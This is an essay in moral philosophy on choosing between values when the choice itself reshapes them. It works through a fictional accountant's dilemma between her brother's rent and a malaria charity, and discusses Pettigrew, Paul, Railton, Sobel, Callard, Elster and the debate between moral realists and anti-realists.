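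Richard Brandt objected that making prejudices consistent with one another doesn't justify them. A slave owner who felt no pity could reach equilibrium without changing anything important. Defenders can answer that the wider version of the method would make him face awkward facts, such as how much he gains from slavery and how little he has listened to slaves. This helps, but the method still starts from judgments that people already find credible, and some people have very few good ones. Bennett advises keeping one's sympathies as sharp as possible, even when one decides not to act on them.

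### A brother in debt

Ellen, an imaginary accountant, says everyone's welfare matters equally. She has set aside $6,000 for a charity that protects children from malaria when her younger brother calls. He has lost his job and will be evicted unless he pays $6,000 in rent. Charity evaluators estimate that it costs several thousand dollars to prevent one death from malaria, so her donation might save a child's life. Her principle favors the charity, yet she feels she can't refuse her brother.

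Her feeling contains several judgments, and experience has trained some of them better than others. She has known her brother for thirty years and has lent him money twice, so her sense that he is telling the truth and would use the money well deserves a good deal of trust. But she has never met a parent who lost a child to malaria, so her sense that his trouble matters more than a child's death does not come from comparing the two. Reading about one such family would give her feelings a fairer chance to respond to both.

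She can also imagine different circumstances. If she would feel just as unable to refuse him money for a vacation, she is probably responding to his disappointment or her mother's opinion rather than his need. If she feels this way only when he is in serious trouble, she can ask what she would expect of a friend whose brother was facing eviction. If she would expect the friend to help, she already accepts something more general than a preference for her own brother.

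Her principle needs checking as well. She should ask what would persuade her that family ties matter in themselves. If she can't think of anything, she is treating her loyalty as a weakness before she has examined it. She should also ask whether she is using the children as a respectable excuse to avoid a difficult brother. If she lists the arguments for each side, the list may favor the charity more than it should, because the cost of saving a life is easier to write down than the value of thirty years with him. But she can't just choose whatever will satisfy her most, as she might with a poster, because the child's life is at stake too.

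Next, she might try to justify her loyalty by her principle. The world probably goes better when siblings look after each other, since they know each other's needs. That would justify some partiality, though hardly enough to outweigh a life. Relying on this justification would also change why she helps him. The philosopher Bernard Williams said that a man who saves his drowning wife because morality permits it in such situations has had "one thought too many". Ellen's brother might feel the same if she paid his rent because of the general benefits of siblings helping each other.

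Alternatively, she could narrow the principle so that everyone's welfare counts equally when she votes, works or chooses a charity, but she may put her family first when they face serious harm. She can then test this on other cases. She still couldn't hire her brother over a better candidate, which seems right to her. But if he needed $6,000 every year, she could spend on him all the money she would ever have donated, which seems wrong. So she adds a limit on how much he can expect and tests the principle again. Splitting the money, with $3,000 for each side, is unattractive here because he might still lose the apartment.

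She may also find that she can pay the rent and make the donation if she keeps her old car for another two years. If she can't do both and chooses her brother, she has to admit that a child she will never meet may die as a result. A doctor who has worked in a malaria ward and hardly knows his own brother could go through the same steps just as carefully and send the money to the charity.

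## By what standard can one choose, if choosing changes the standard?

If Ellen pays her brother's rent, he may find work, name a daughter after her and have her to dinner on Sundays. A few years later, family could mean more to her, and she could be sure she chose well. If she sends the $6,000 to the malaria charity, she may read its reports, befriend other donors and become equally sure she was right. In either case, she would think she'd have missed something important by choosing differently.

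According to the feedback argument, a person who endorses a set of values tends to acquire them. She will then judge her choice by those values and probably approve of it, which we can call self-confirming endorsement. Her later satisfaction is weak evidence that she chose well, because she might have been just as satisfied with the set she rejected. In the toy model with two stable points, both the devoted runner and the woman who never runs could be satisfied with their choices.

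### Being glad afterward

Being glad of a choice afterward can be weak evidence that it was right. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Ellen starts out 50% confident that paying the rent is right. She expects a 95% chance of being glad she paid if it is right, and an 85% chance if it is wrong. If she is later glad, the probability that she was right rises only to 0.95/(0.95 + 0.85), or about 53%. If she regrets it, the probability falls to 0.05/(0.05 + 0.15), or 25%. Regret would be stronger evidence because it would have appeared despite everything that pushes her toward approval.

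Some choices make regret just as uninformative. *Choosing for Changing Selves* (Pettigrew, 2018) describes Cheragh, who is deciding whether to write a novel she has had in mind for five years. Writing it would raise her literary standards, and the book would fall short of the new ones, so she would wish she hadn't written it. If she didn't write it, she would keep her present standards, know that the book would have met them, and wish she had written it.

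Another of Pettigrew's characters, Deborah, has a virus. If she conceives now, her child will very probably develop an aggressive cancer at around forty, but if she waits three months, the child won't face that risk. She much prefers to wait. Yet if she conceived now, she would probably come to love the child so much that she wouldn't swap him for the healthy one she might have had. She can be almost certain that she would be glad she hadn't waited, but that still seems a poor reason to conceive now. Her gladness would come from a bond that doesn't exist yet, and it wouldn't reduce the child's risk of cancer.

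The same problem affects public policy. Some defenders of nudges, which steer people's choices without forbidding anything, say that a nudge is legitimate if the people it steers approve of it by their own standards. In a later paper, Pettigrew discusses L. A. Paul and Cass Sunstein's objection that people may approve afterward only because the nudge changed their values. If a city nudged its residents into volunteering, nearly all of them might be glad it did, partly because volunteers tend to come to value volunteering.

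### A landscape that shifts

In the online essay *Values Form a Shifting Landscape (and why you might care)*, Vojta Kovařík pictures every possible set of values as a point on a map, with similar sets close together. A person rates each set by how much she would like to adopt and keep it, if she could do so by pressing a magic button. Her ratings form a landscape of hills and valleys. If she moves to another point, her values change, so she rates the whole map differently.

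Here are some invented ratings for Ellen, whose present values are a mixture of loyalty to her family and concern for everyone.

| Who is rating | Present mixture | Family first | Everyone equally |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ellen now | 5 | 6 | 7 |
| Ellen after putting family first | 3 | 9 | 2 |
| Ellen after treating everyone equally | 4 | 3 | 8 |

The ratings in the table stay the same throughout. When her values change, she only starts to read from a different row.

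Kovařík uses two meat-eaters, Leela and Morty, to show that a change can look good beforehand and either good or bad afterward. Both would like to become vegans, but Leela would be glad of the change and Morty would regret it. A person can also drift a long way by small steps that she doesn't mind. For example, she might take a slightly better paid and slightly less useful job every three years, and end up in a career that would have appalled her at twenty-five. Other value sets are stable, because every small change looks worse to the person who holds them. Both of the sets in the table that Ellen might adopt are stable.

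Kovařík mentions several aims a person might have. One is to look for the stable set of values that seems best to her now, which for Ellen is treating everyone equally, with a rating of 7. Another is to ignore her present values and look for the stable set that scores highest by its own standard, which is putting family first, with a 9. A third is to look for a compromise between these aims.

A high rating from Ellen while she holds a set of values is a poor reason to choose that set, because this standard favors the most self-approving values. A 9 she gives under one set also may not mean more than an 8 she gives under another. One way to put the ratings on a common scale is to rescale each row so that its lowest number becomes 0 and its highest becomes 1. But then every set rated above all the others in its own row scores exactly 1 there, so both of Ellen's stable sets tie.

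The picture is deliberately simple. It shows that people may end up approving of a change they would once have rejected, whether that change came from abolishing slavery or from brainwashing. As Kovařík says, it can't show how the two differ.

### Judging by one's present values

The obvious standard is the values a person has now. If Ellen has to decide today, she has no other values to decide with. Present values can even give a person reason to change them. Giang, another of Pettigrew's characters, cares only for serious books, films and conversation, but would like to care slightly less about seriousness and slightly more about fun. He thinks he would if he spent more time with his friend Gail, who has the balance he admires.

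But present values may themselves be in doubt. Ellen's present values conflict with each other, so telling her to follow them doesn't help her choose between them. She also could have rated treating everyone equally a 5 instead of a 7 if she had just spent a long evening with her brother.

Present values also seem to have no authority over some later matters. Erik's pension scheme offers him a free trip to a theme park when he is ninety if he pays an extra £50 this month. He would love the trip today but would probably hate it at ninety, so he would be foolish to decide by today's taste. Fernando's scheme offers to give 10% of his pension to effective charities after he retires, a choice he can't later reverse. He approves now, but he expects that as an old man he would rather leave the money to his children.

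Fernando has a better case than Erik for binding his older self. Erik likes roller coasters but doesn't think that people ought to. Fernando thinks that strangers in need matter whether or not he goes on caring about them, and he may see his later preference as a loss of perspective. But the older Fernando could also say that his younger self lacked perspective in neglecting his children.

### Giving every self some weight

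Pettigrew's solution is to treat a person as a group made up of her past, present and future selves. The present self decides for the group, so she should take the others' values into account. Open for Debate's *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2021) traces the idea of a person as many selves to David Hume and, on some readings, to the Buddhist doctrine that there is no unchanging self.

On this approach, a person uses her present beliefs about what is likely to happen, but values each outcome by a weighted average:

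*U* = *w*₁*u*₁ + *w*₂*u*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*u*ₙ,

where each *u* is how much one of her selves values the outcome, each *w* is that self's weight, and the weights add up to 1.

Pettigrew's character Aneri is choosing between training as a police officer and working in conservation. She slightly prefers conformity to making her own decisions. Conservation would suit her present values well, and police work would frustrate her. But people's values tend to adapt to their jobs, so if she joined the police, she would probably come to value conformity more. Police work would then suit her very slightly better than conservation would suit her now.

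To use invented scores, let conservation be worth 7 to her present self and police work 4, and let police work be worth 7.2 to the self she would become as an officer. If she works in conservation, her values stay the same, so it scores 7. If *w* is the weight of her present self, police work scores

4*w* + 7.2(1 − *w*).

This is more than 7 only if *w* is below about 0.06, so she should choose conservation unless she gives her present self almost no weight. Even if only the future counted, she would have to be about 94% sure that her values would change for police work to be the better choice.

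Aneri's choice is easy because nearly any weights give the same answer. Fernando's is harder because the answer depends on how much weight his present and retired selves each get. Suppose the donation is worth 8 to him now and 4 in retirement, while leaving the money to his children is worth 5 now and 9 in retirement. The donation wins only if his present self gets more than 62.5% of the weight, and reasonable people could disagree about whether it should.

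Pettigrew thinks future selves must have some weight because the decision affects them, though the present self may be entitled to somewhat more. Past selves may also deserve some weight if they made sacrifices that benefit the present self. His character Blandine wanted for years to play in a band, but has lost all interest in music and now wants to study physics. If friends offer her a place in a band, she hardly seems to owe it to her teenage self to accept. She might owe her teenage self more if that self had gone without holidays to pay for the degree she is about to start. Pettigrew grants that such considerations leave "a lot of wiggle room", so the present self has to decide how much the other selves count, and she will use her present values to decide.

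Some of the selves will also exist only if she makes a particular choice. *Open for Debate* gives the example of emigration, citing research by the psychologist Anat Bardi which suggests that emigrants' values move toward those of their new country. A woman considering a move to Canada might count the preferences of the Canadian she would become as a reason to go, much as someone might have a child because the child would be grateful to have been born. But if she stays, that Canadian will never exist to be disappointed.

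### Choices that one can't imagine from the inside

The weighted average needs a figure for how much each future self would value her life. L. A. Paul argues in *Transformative Experience* (2014) that people often can't supply one. Some experiences teach a person something she couldn't have learned any other way, as when someone blind from birth first sees color. Some also change what she cares about. When an experience does both, as having a child often does, she can't find out what her new life would be like by imagining it.

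Paul's best-known example is an offer to become a vampire. All your friends have accepted and say that life as a vampire is wonderful, but that a human couldn't understand why. You can't imagine that life well enough to judge for yourself. You also can't simply take their word for it, because they are judging by vampire values, which you would acquire only by accepting the offer.

Someone considering parenthood can ask parents or read surveys of thousands of them. Their answers help her judge the effects on things she already cares about, such as sleep, money and time with friends. They are less help in judging whether the devotion parents report would make up for losing those things, since only people who have that devotion can report it. Paul also worries that a person who relied entirely on surveys would leave her own point of view out of one of the most important decisions of her life.

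Paul suggests that people could choose for the sake of revelation, asking whether they want to find out who they would become. This suits someone curious about parenthood. But almost any drastic change, including joining a cult, would reveal something, so people can't decide which change to make by curiosity alone.

### Asking a better-informed self

Perhaps a person should follow the advice of someone like herself who knows everything relevant. David Lewis gives a general version of this idea in *Dispositional theories of value* (2009, first published 1989). Roughly, something is a value if we would be disposed to value it under ideal conditions, which for Lewis means when we imagine it as fully as possible.

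Railton (1986), in *Moral Realism*, works out a version for what is good for a particular person. Call the person A, and let A+ be A with complete and vivid knowledge of himself and his situation, and no faults in his reasoning about how to achieve his ends. What is good for A is what A+ would want A to want, or to seek, if A+ were in A's place. This last condition is necessary because the two may need different things. A+ doesn't want more information for himself, since he already has it all, but he might well want A to get some.

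Railton's example is Lonnie, a homesick traveler with an upset stomach who craves a glass of milk. Lonnie doesn't know that he is dehydrated and that milk would make him worse. Lonnie-Plus, who knows this, would want him to drink clear liquids, though Lonnie finds them unappetizing. Tad, a traveler in the same condition, drinks clear liquids and soon feels better.

Tad already wanted to feel better before he drank, and he feels better by that same standard afterward, so his recovery isn't self-confirming. The adviser therefore works well when a person's aims stay the same but she is wrong about how to achieve them. It is much less clear that the adviser can help her choose between aims.

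Sobel (1994) argued in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* that the approach is unworkable, and Rosati (1995) raised similar doubts in *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good*. Rosati's examples include choosing between a religious life and a secular one. To compare them fairly, an adviser would have to know what each is like for the person living it. If she lived the religious life first, she would begin the secular one with memories of prayer and vows that few secular people have. If somebody erased her memory in between, she would judge each life without knowing the other. As Shemmer (2011) puts the objection in *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires*, the adviser would have to occupy conflicting points of view at the same time.

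An adviser with fewer limits than a human being may also value different things. Murphy (1999) quotes Sobel's remark that the limitations we imagine away help to shape our capacity to value. For example, a woman might treasure an old friend partly because she has time for only a few close friendships, and a being with endless time and perfect recall might not understand why.

Defenders can reply that the adviser doesn't have to rank every pair of lives. Most people can tell that a life of constant pain is worse than an ordinary one without living both, and if some lives are too different to compare, a good theory should treat them as incomparable. This defense is reasonable, but it leaves the person without an answer in the kind of case Rosati describes.

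Shemmer adds that the adviser may have changed in ways that the information didn't require. For example, a man's fully informed self might undergo a religious conversion, which the facts allow but don't require, and then want him to convert too. From the man's present point of view, that would be unreasonable. Requiring the adviser to be benevolent doesn't help, because benevolence means wanting what is good for the man, and the theory is supposed to explain what is good for him. Shemmer suggests a modest restriction, which is that the adviser should give only advice that someone the man has reason to trust could see is justified.

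The philosopher David Enoch asks why anyone who thinks desires create value should prefer informed desires. People change a watch's battery so that it shows the correct time, which doesn't depend on the watch. If the watch determined the time, it could never be wrong, and there would be no reason to improve it. Similarly, improving someone's desires seems to make sense only if there is an independent truth about value for them to match.

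Sobel (2009) answers him in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, despite having attacked the theory fifteen years earlier. Sobel says the point of giving people information is to make sure they are responding to what an option is really like. To learn which ice cream a man likes best, a careful tester would have him clear his palate between flavors and would vary their order. The tester doesn't need to believe that one flavor is objectively the best.

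Sobel's answer is convincing when tasting licorice doesn't change the man's preferences. But if he comes to like it only by eating it every day for a month, the test has partly produced the taste it was meant to detect. Railton recognizes that the information given to A may disturb the interests we want to measure. He also says it is a "big 'if'" whether the order in which A learns things makes no difference in the end.

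In *On the limits of idealized values*, Carlsmith (2021) suggests that how a person reflects can affect which values she ends up with. He imagines a novel that contains no falsehoods but regularly turns its readers into egoists. An altruist learns that it would do the same to her. Before reading it, she sees this change as a kind of brainwashing, but afterward she would see it as insight. If her ideal self has read everything, it is an egoist, unless another book had already changed her in a way that prevented this. She could use only methods of reflection that she approves of now, but her present approval may be mistaken. If she instead uses methods that her ideal self would approve of, nearly any method could qualify, including brainwashing, as long as it left her approving of it.

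Different ways of idealizing someone may still lead to many of the same conclusions. Carlsmith suggests that hardly any of a person's plausible ideal selves would devote their lives to eating bricks or torturing cats. If all the better-informed versions of Ellen would agree that she shouldn't spend the $6,000 on a handbag, she can take that advice even if they disagree about her brother.

### Acting for a value one only partly understands

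An ideal adviser already has the values in question, but Agnes Callard's *Aspiration* (2018) starts from people who don't yet have them. A student who finds symphonies dull may enroll in a music appreciation class because she suspects she is missing something. She can't give a music lover's reasons, since she doesn't love music. But she wants more than an easy grade. If she got the grade and still found symphonies dull, she would think the class had failed. She may need the prospect of a grade or some chocolate to stay awake until she can hear what is good about the music.

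Callard calls reasons like the student's proleptic, meaning that the student acts now on a value she expects to understand better later. Aspiration differs from ambition, in which a person pursues something she already appreciates fully, such as money. Giang's reasons are also proleptic. He can't say what is good about frivolity, but he can see that Gail is better company than he is.

This partly answers Paul. A parent-to-be can look after a niece for a week, notice a few moments of unexpected tenderness and get some idea, though not a complete one, of what more of that tenderness would be like. Aspiring gradually also gives her chances to notice that something is going wrong, which a vampire's bite wouldn't.

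However, bad values can attract people in the same way. A boy who runs errands for gangsters may sense something in their loyalty and daring that he can't yet appreciate, and feel that he understands it better each year. Callard describes aspiration as learning, and people can learn only if there is something to learn, but the boy would describe his progress as learning too.

### Sour grapes

The boy's values might look suspect because of how he acquired them. Jon Elster's *Sour Grapes* (1983) takes its title from the fable of the fox who can't reach some grapes and decides they are sour. Elster calls preferences like the fox's adaptive. They change to fit what is available, without the person intending or noticing it, which spares him the frustration of wanting what he can't have.

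People can also adjust to their limits deliberately. A violinist who injures her hand and can never perform again might decide that performing was always vain and shallow, as the fox decides that the grapes are sour. Or she might go on thinking that performing was wonderful and set out to become absorbed in teaching. Her regard for teaching would be no worse because an injury led to it. Elster observes that adaptive preferences tend to lower a person's opinion of what she can't have, while deliberate planning tends to raise her opinion of what she can.

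John Christman's 1991 historical theory of autonomy offers a standard that might distinguish the two. He asks whether the person resisted the process that gave her the desire, or would have resisted it if she had paid attention. Her reflection must also be reasonably clear, and the process must not have disabled her ability to reflect.

The standard works well for the fox. If he saw that his opinion of the grapes depended only on the height of the branch, he would have to admit that he didn't know how they tasted. It also works well for the violinist who took up teaching, since she knows exactly how she came to care about it and doesn't mind. The violinist who decided that performing was shallow would probably be embarrassed to learn why.

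Asking whether a person approves of how her values were formed works less well when she began adapting to her circumstances early. A woman from a village where the secondary school admits only boys may sincerely believe that study is unsuitable for women. When someone explains that her parents taught her this because there was no school for her, she says that they were wise to spare her the disappointment. She has considered how her belief was formed and approves, but her approval is probably another product of the same upbringing.

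Christman could answer that her upbringing left her unable to question it. That may be true, but we would need evidence beyond our dislike of her conclusion. We could find out whether she can describe what an educated woman might enjoy, and whether she can question other things her parents taught her. If she can do both and still approves, the historical standard has to accept her view as her own.

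Opening the school to girls would provide better evidence. If the women of the village lost their distaste for study within a year, their exclusion had probably been sustaining it. This isn't a complete test either, because people also come to like wherever they happen to live. A man might prefer the country while he lives there and the city once he has moved, without deceiving himself in either case. It matters more whether he has tried both. Unlike the fox, who never tasted the grapes, a man who has lived in both places, moved back to the country and still prefers the city has probably learned something about the two.

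A person can also apply the historical standard before choosing. The boy could ask whether the gangsters would mind if he talked to people who had left, and whether he would still admire them if they weren't paying him. A process that can change his values only while he doesn't examine it closely is suspect. But meeting the standard doesn't show that his new values would be good, because a person can acquire cruel values while understanding exactly how he is acquiring them.

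### If some values are correct, and if none are

Moral realists hold that some values are correct whatever anyone thinks of them. If they are right, endorsing your own values does very little to show that they are correct. A slave owner may have liked his values and approved of how he acquired them, but he was still wrong. Choosing values would then be partly a matter of finding the correct answer, as in medicine or history.

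Realists disagree about what the facts are. *The despair of normative realism bot* describes the non-naturalist version, on which facts about what people should do exist over and above the natural world that science describes. Railton thinks that facts about what is good for someone are natural facts, such as facts about Lonnie's body and his circumstances. He says that a realist's facts should be independent of what we think about them but able to affect us and so correct our beliefs. Lonnie may be sure he needs milk, but he will feel worse if he drinks it. Zhuang (2025) argues in *An Objection to Railton's Full-Information Analysis of Non-Moral Value* that the analysis has trouble achieving all its goals, particularly with things that are good for a person in themselves.

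The two Ellens show how hard the correction can be. Each is content, so neither gets a signal like Lonnie's worsening stomach. If putting family first is a mistake, the Ellen who does so never meets the people it harms. A realist can tell her that she may be wrong, but she has to find out using reactions and arguments that her choices have helped to shape.

Realism also doesn't imply that everyone should have the same values. The philosopher Kirwin points out that if one person likes vanilla ice cream and another likes peanut butter, it would be strange to insist that one of them is mistaken. Railton's realism allows for this, though many people take it as a reason to reject realism about personal values altogether. Different things can be good for people with different constitutions, so the runner and the woman who never runs might both have chosen well.

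Anti-realists think that no values are correct independently of what anyone values, but they can still say that Ellen is mistaken in any of several ways. She might be wrong about the facts, for example if the charity is a fraud. Her preferences might be circular. If she prefers Rome to Paris, Paris to Vienna and Vienna to Rome, and will pay $10 each time to trade her ticket for one she prefers, she can spend $30 and end up with the ticket she started with. She might also be wrong about why she cares. If she discovered that she supported the charity mainly to impress a colleague, she might stop supporting it.

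She can also judge a choice by standards she would still hold after making it. Ellen would value honesty whichever course she took, so if one required her to lie to her brother about having no savings, she would count the lie against it either way. This is a better test than asking which choice would leave her more pleased with herself, but it gives no answer where the two choices would leave her with different values.

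Anti-realism limits the criticism one can make of a man who is coherent, well informed and cruel. An anti-realist can condemn him, protect people from him and try to change him on the basis of her own values, without needing his agreement. But she can't say that he has overlooked a reason that applies to him whatever he cares about. A realist can say this, though it probably won't persuade him. The realist's confidence that cruelty is wrong will also rest on much the same reactions and arguments as the anti-realist's.

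A realist and Carlsmith would advise Ellen differently only at the end. Suppose she has checked her facts, faced the history of her loyalties, spent time with both her brother and the doctor from the malaria ward, and still finds that either value set would suit her. A realist will say that one of them may still be wrong, so she should keep looking for reasons and stay open to correction after she chooses. Carlsmith thinks people can't settle such questions by predicting what a better version of themselves would say. They have to create themselves partly by choosing, often before they know everything they'd like to. On his view, there may be no further fact for Ellen to discover about which of the two women she should become.
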